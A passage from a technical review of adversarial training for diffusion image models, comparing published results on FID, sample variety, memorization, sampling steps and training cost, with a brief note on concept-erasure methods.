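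*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for RECE, which edits the model's weights with a formula instead of training it. RECE was slightly more robust to hostile prompts than the paper's own method but did more harm to general concepts. According to *TEA* (2026), training-free methods remain vulnerable to hostile prompts, while training-based methods often require a lot of computation and can damage unrelated images.

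### What should stay the same?

All these methods require something to stay the same under attack, but not always the same quantity:

| Method | What the attacker changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| ADBM | The image before noising | The clean-image estimate |
| Liu and colleagues | The image before noising | The clean-image estimate |
| AToP | The image before purification | The predicted category |
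| FlowPure | The image before purification | The purified image |
| AdvUnlearn | The prompt | The noise prediction, approximately |

For ADBM and Liu and colleagues' method, the requirement is the equivariance condition described earlier. FlowPure's output has to change by the opposite of the attack to keep the purified image the same. AToP is closest to adversarial training for classifiers, because its classification term depends only on the final category.

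Of the methods here, AdvUnlearn is the only one for which an unchanged noise prediction makes sense, because an adversarial prompt does not alter the noisy image or the noise in it. Ideally, the model would make the same harmless prediction for every prompt that might revive the concept. The loss in the paper only approximates this, because its target depends on the original model's output for each prompt. The loss term for ordinary prompts also keeps the noise prediction constant, but it compares the fine-tuned model with the original rather than an ordinary prompt with an adversarial version of it.

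## What does adversarial training cost in image quality, variety and computing time?

The two main papers disagree about whether adversarial training helps or hurts when the training images are clean. Briglia and colleagues found that it worsened FID on all three datasets for which they report clean results:

| Dataset | DDPM, ordinary | DDPM, adversarial | DDIM, ordinary | DDIM, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
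| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 28.68 | 11.62 | 31.20 |
| CelebA | 3.49 | 19.83 | 6.19 | 17.59 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 9.90 | 57.13 | 27.00 | 48.80 |

When Briglia and colleagues used the DDPM sampler, adversarial training made FID four to six times as high. They call this a slight increase, which understates it. Wang and colleagues also trained on clean images, but adversarial training lowered FID in most of their comparisons.

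Fine-tuning does not explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues' method also overtook ordinary training on CIFAR-10 when they trained from scratch. The number of sampling steps probably doesn't explain it either. Briglia and colleagues used 1,000 steps and Wang and colleagues mostly used 50 or fewer, but Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model still had the better FID (2.46 against 3.02) with 200 steps of IDDPM on CIFAR-10.

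### The size of the perturbation

A more likely explanation is that Briglia and colleagues use much larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues take a few steps of length 0.1, for a total of at most 0.4. If that total is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, each value changes by about 0.007. At σₜ = 0.5, Briglia and colleagues let each value change by up to 0.28, more than half the standard deviation of the noise.

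In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, how much the penalty shrinks the spread of the generated data depends on k, which grows with the square of the perturbation. At σₜ = 0.5, random perturbations within Briglia and colleagues' bound give a k of about 0.1 and reduce the standard deviation by about 5%. Perturbations as small as Wang and colleagues' give a k of about 0.0002 and reduce it by only 0.01%. Their loss also contains the cross term described earlier, which acts on the denoiser's existing errors. Their method can therefore correct errors with very little smoothing.

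Briglia and colleagues limit each value separately, while Wang and colleagues usually limit the overall length. This difference in the type of limit does not ruin image quality on its own. When Wang and colleagues tried a separate limit on each value, FID on CIFAR-10 at 50 steps was 3.87 with IDDPM and 3.63 with DDIM, better than the 4.34 and 4.15 from ordinary fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations, with attack steps of 0.5 and a total length of up to 2, gave a worse FID than ordinary fine-tuning at 5 to 10 sampling steps but a better one at 20 and 50. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, attack steps of 0.8 gave an FID of 4.25 at 50 sampling steps, compared with 5.26 for ordinary fine-tuning. Briglia and colleagues used still larger perturbations, in which the random starts alone have a length of about 9 at σₜ = 0.5. Neither paper tested the sizes in between, so the size at which smoothing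 begins to outweigh the benefit is unknown.

Training time may also account for part of the gap. Briglia and colleagues compared images from early and late in training and found that their models learned the overall appearance first and the details later. Late in training, models trained on clean bedroom images still produced smooth images, but with more detail than before. Longer training might therefore lower the FID of 57.13.

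### Why noisy training data can give a better score

With the DDPM sampler, the adversarially trained models had better FID scores when trained on noisy images than on clean ones. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 90% of the training images lowered FID from 28.68 to 24.70 on CIFAR-10, from 19.83 to 14.54 on CelebA and from 57.13 to 44.07 on bedrooms.

The shrinking effect of the penalty can explain this. Suppose some fine pattern in the clean images has a standard deviation of 0.21, and k is 0.2. After clean training, the model generates the pattern with a standard deviation of only 0.19. The noise raises the standard deviation in the training data to 0.23, and the penalty reduces it back to 0.21. The model now generates the right amount of variation, so FID can improve even though some of the variation is noise rather than real texture.

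This explanation is incomplete. With noise of 0.2, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.26, which is too high, yet FID on CIFAR-10 stayed at 24.81. With the DDIM sampler, training on noisy data improved FID only on CIFAR-10. On CelebA and bedrooms, FID was almost the same with clean training data as with noise of 0.1.

### Are the smoother images really worse?

Briglia and colleagues argue that FID penalizes their models for removing the clutter and noise typical of CIFAR-10 backgrounds. They show 300 images from each model and say that the objects and animals in the smoother images are still easy to recognize.

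The Inception Score gives some reason to doubt that the penalty removes only background clutter. Unlike FID, this score doesn't compare the generated images with real photographs, so it should hold steady or rise if only clutter is lost. Instead, it fell from 8.95 to 7.04 on clean CIFAR-10 and from 2.61 to 2.13 on CelebA. The fall shows that FID is not the only measure that gets worse, but it doesn't prove that the objects look worse to a person, because the classifier used to compute the score may rely on fine texture that people don't need.

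The argument is weakest for bedrooms, where the furniture, walls and fabrics are the subject of the picture. Briglia and colleagues write that smoothing removes fine-grained information from clean bedroom images and reduces their variety. They also say the model does not suffer mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Even if that is true, a model can lose a lot of variety without collapsing.

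Wang and colleagues measured variety directly, using recall. They compared adversarial training with ADM in 40 settings, covering two datasets, four samplers and five step counts. Recall rose or stayed the same in 30 of them, and the largest fall was from 0.47 to 0.43. A classifier trained on both real and generated CIFAR-10 images was also slightly more accurate when the generated images came from the adversarially trained model (95.4% against 95.0%). With small perturbations, adversarial training seems to reduce variety little, if at all.

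### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The weight λ controls how strongly Briglia and colleagues' penalty smooths the images. They compared weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on images of bedrooms. With λ = 0.1, the generated images still contained visible noise when the training data were noisy. Raising λ to 0.2 removed most of this noise but also detail from the furniture. With clean training data, a higher weight only made the images too smooth.

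Briglia and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in classifiers. Zhang and colleagues measured both for TRADES at several weights, so a user could choose a compromise. For diffusion models, the evidence is sample images, many from early in training, without FIDs for each weight.

The missing scores matter most for clean data. In the Gaussian example, k is proportional to λ, so lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the loss in standard deviation from 3–11% to 1–4%. A weight low enough to preserve variety might even improve FID, as Wang and colleagues' method does, but it would probably leave more noise in a model trained on corrupted images.

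### Does the model copy fewer training images?

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images almost exactly. This memorization can expose private or copyrighted pictures. Briglia and colleagues trained an ordinary DDPM and their own model on clean CIFAR-10 and generated 50,000 images with each. They measured how similar each generated image was to the training images using DINOv2, a network that turns images into lists of features. A similarity of 0.9 or more roughly corresponds to the same photograph.

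In the histograms, a fair number of the ordinary model's images scored above 0.9. The adversarially trained model's scores were much lower overall, and fewer of its images passed that threshold. Briglia and colleagues conclude that their model memorizes less, but they give no counts.

The model may produce fewer near-copies only because it smooths its images. If it reproduces a training photograph but removes the texture, the similarity might fall from 0.95 to 0.85, and the image would no longer count as a copy even though a person would recognise it. The whole histogram moved, not just the part above 0.9, which fits this explanation. Measuring similarity to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which the model never trained on, would help test this. If that similarity fell by the same amount, the shift would be weak evidence of less memorization.

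Smoothing might also actually reduce copying. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) starts from the fact that a network could generate only copies if it fitted its training set perfectly. Its score would be a weighted sum of pulls toward the training images, where each weight is the probability that the noisy input came from that image. Near the end of sampling, one image usually has almost all the weight, and the sampler moves to it. A tiny change in the input can shift the weight to another image.

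Real networks learn a smoother function, which lets several nearby training images influence the result. Zhou and colleagues increase this effect with a temperature, a number that divides the exponents in the weights and so makes them more equal. Suppose the training set contains only +1 and −1, and ᾱₜ is 0.99. When the noisy value moves from −0.02 to 0.02, the perfect denoiser's clean estimate changes from −0.96 to 0.96. With a temperature of 10, it changes only from −0.20 to 0.20.

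They report that this reduces memorization while keeping image quality high, but warn that too high a temperature mixes training images that are too different, and the results stop looking like real images. Briglia and colleagues' penalty also discourages sudden jumps in the clean estimate, so it could reduce copying by the same mechanism. Their experiment can't show how much of the shift comes from this mechanism and how much from lost texture.

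Slower learning is another possible cause. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began much later with larger datasets, after roughly 300 updates per training image, which would be about 300,000 updates for 1,000 images. FID stayed flat while copying increased, so it didn't reveal it.

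If adversarial training slows learning, a model could copy less simply because it is at an earlier stage. Briglia and colleagues observed that details appear late, which makes this plausible. A fair test would compare both models at several points in training.

Bonnaire and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the ordinary model's images above the 0.9 threshold may only resemble a training image. At 300 updates per image, a model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would begin copying only after 15 million updates, while Wang and colleagues' pretrained CIFAR-10 model took 250,000. This extrapolation is rough, because the datasets and training methods differ and wider networks begin to copy sooner. Other images above the threshold may be copies of pictures that appear more than once in the dataset, which Zhou and colleagues note are especially likely to be memorized.

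Bonnaire and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a generated image as a copy only if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A slightly smoothed copy would still count if it stayed much closer to its original than to any other training image.

### Fewer sampling steps

Briglia and colleagues also claim that their model needs fewer sampling steps. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 and compared the two models at different step counts:

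| Steps | FID, ordinary | FID, adversarial | Inception Score, ordinary | Inception Score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 224.38 | 37.89 | 3.33 | 6.39 |
| 500 | 28.07 | 24.34 | 8.46 | 7.53 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 28.68 | 8.95 | 7.04 |

The adversarially trained model had a far better FID at 300 steps and a slightly better one at 500. However, the ordinary model's FID of 224.38 at 300 steps is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues' unmodified model scored 4.55 on the same dataset with 50 steps, and Ning and colleagues found that ordinary models often did best with 100 to 300 steps. Differences between the networks are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the ordinary model's sampler was probably not set up properly for 300 steps.

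One possible sampling mistake would produce this pattern. A correct short run covers the whole range of noise levels in larger steps, but the sampler may instead have started from pure noise and run only the last 300 of the 1,000 original steps. In the original DDPM schedule, ᾱₜ is about 0.40 at step 300, so the denoiser was trained on inputs in which much of the image is already visible at that step. Giving it pure noise, which contains no image, would produce very poor results. The same mistake would do less damage in a 500-step run, because ᾱₜ is only 0.08 at step 500. This is only a guess, which the released code could confirm or rule out.

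If the sampler was badly configured, the results would show that adversarial training makes a model more tolerant of that fault. This is a kind of robustness, but it wouldn't save users time, because an ordinary model with a correctly configured sampler would do better with far fewer steps.

It is also surprising that the adversarially trained model scored better with 500 steps (24.34) than with 1,000 (28.68). Briglia and colleagues describe the 500-step images as brighter and more saturated, with better object detail, and suggest they may be closer to real CIFAR-10 images. Errors from the shorter run may have offset some of the smoothing.

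Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that adversarial training can save sampling steps. In two comparisons, it roughly halved the number of steps needed for a given quality. With IDDPM on CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained model reached an FID of 3.34 in 50 steps, while the ordinary fine-tuned model needed 100. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained model had an FID of 4.01 at 50 steps, close to the ordinary model's 3.88 at 100.

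### Training time

Briglia and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Their method needs five passes: two forward and two backward, because the loss includes a second, perturbed input, and another backward pass to find the perturbation.

This count leaves out the forward pass at the random starting point of the search. Including it gives six passes, or three times the ordinary computing time if all passes take equally long. Training with random perturbations takes about twice as long as ordinary training. None of these versions slows down a sampling step, since the finished network is the same size as before.

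The "free" method needs much less computation. Wang and colleagues say that it adds none to ordinary training, which is true for a fixed number of updates. But the model reuses each batch, so with five passes per batch it trains on a fifth as many fresh batches in the same number of updates. Their FIDs already include any harm from this repetition, since the ordinary models they compared against had the same number of updates.

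Fine-tuning avoids training from scratch but still adds to the total computation. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, it required 60% as many updates as pretraining on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% as many on ImageNet.

Briglia and colleagues can also reduce their training cost by applying the penalty only at the end. In a run of 500 epochs, for example, using it for the last 100 would make training 1.3 times as long instead of 2.5 times. They tested this on CelebA with noise in 90% of the images:

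| Noise | Ordinary | Penalty in last 100 epochs | Penalty throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.4 | 23.3 | 14.54 |
| 0.2 | 100.68 | 25.8 | 16.53 |

Part of the gap between using adversarial training late and using it throughout may come from the experimental set-up, because at noise 0.1 the ordinary model scored 65.4 in the fine-tuning experiment and 54.90 in the main one. The paper does not report the effect of late use on a model trained on clean images. It might do less damage there, since the model would have learned the details before the smoothing began.

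Briglia and colleagues call the extra training time an investment, because developers train a model once and may then run it many times. This is reasonable if the model needs fewer sampling steps, but the evidence for fewer steps is much stronger for Wang and colleagues' method, which also takes less computing time to train.

### Larger models

Neither group has pretrained a large text-to-image model with adversarial perturbations. Briglia and colleagues' largest images were 256 × 256 bedrooms, from a dataset of about 303,000 photographs. Their largest dataset was ImageNet, with 1.28 million images reduced to 64 × 64. They report FIDs for ImageNet only with noisy training data. They plan to extend the method to EDM, a newer diffusion model, and to fine-tuning larger models.

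Wang and colleagues trained a 512 × 512 consistency model for 100,000 updates on 650,000 captioned images, starting from the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and using two or three adversarial passes per batch. FID improved at every step count, which is encouraging for larger models. But consistency training uses a different loss, which trains the model to give the same clean image with or without the perturbation.

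Shen and colleagues used a discriminator-based method to fine-tune larger and newer models, including Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, and report better image quality. Their results suggest that the mismatch between training and sampling still matters in large models, but do not show that worst-case perturbations would reduce it.
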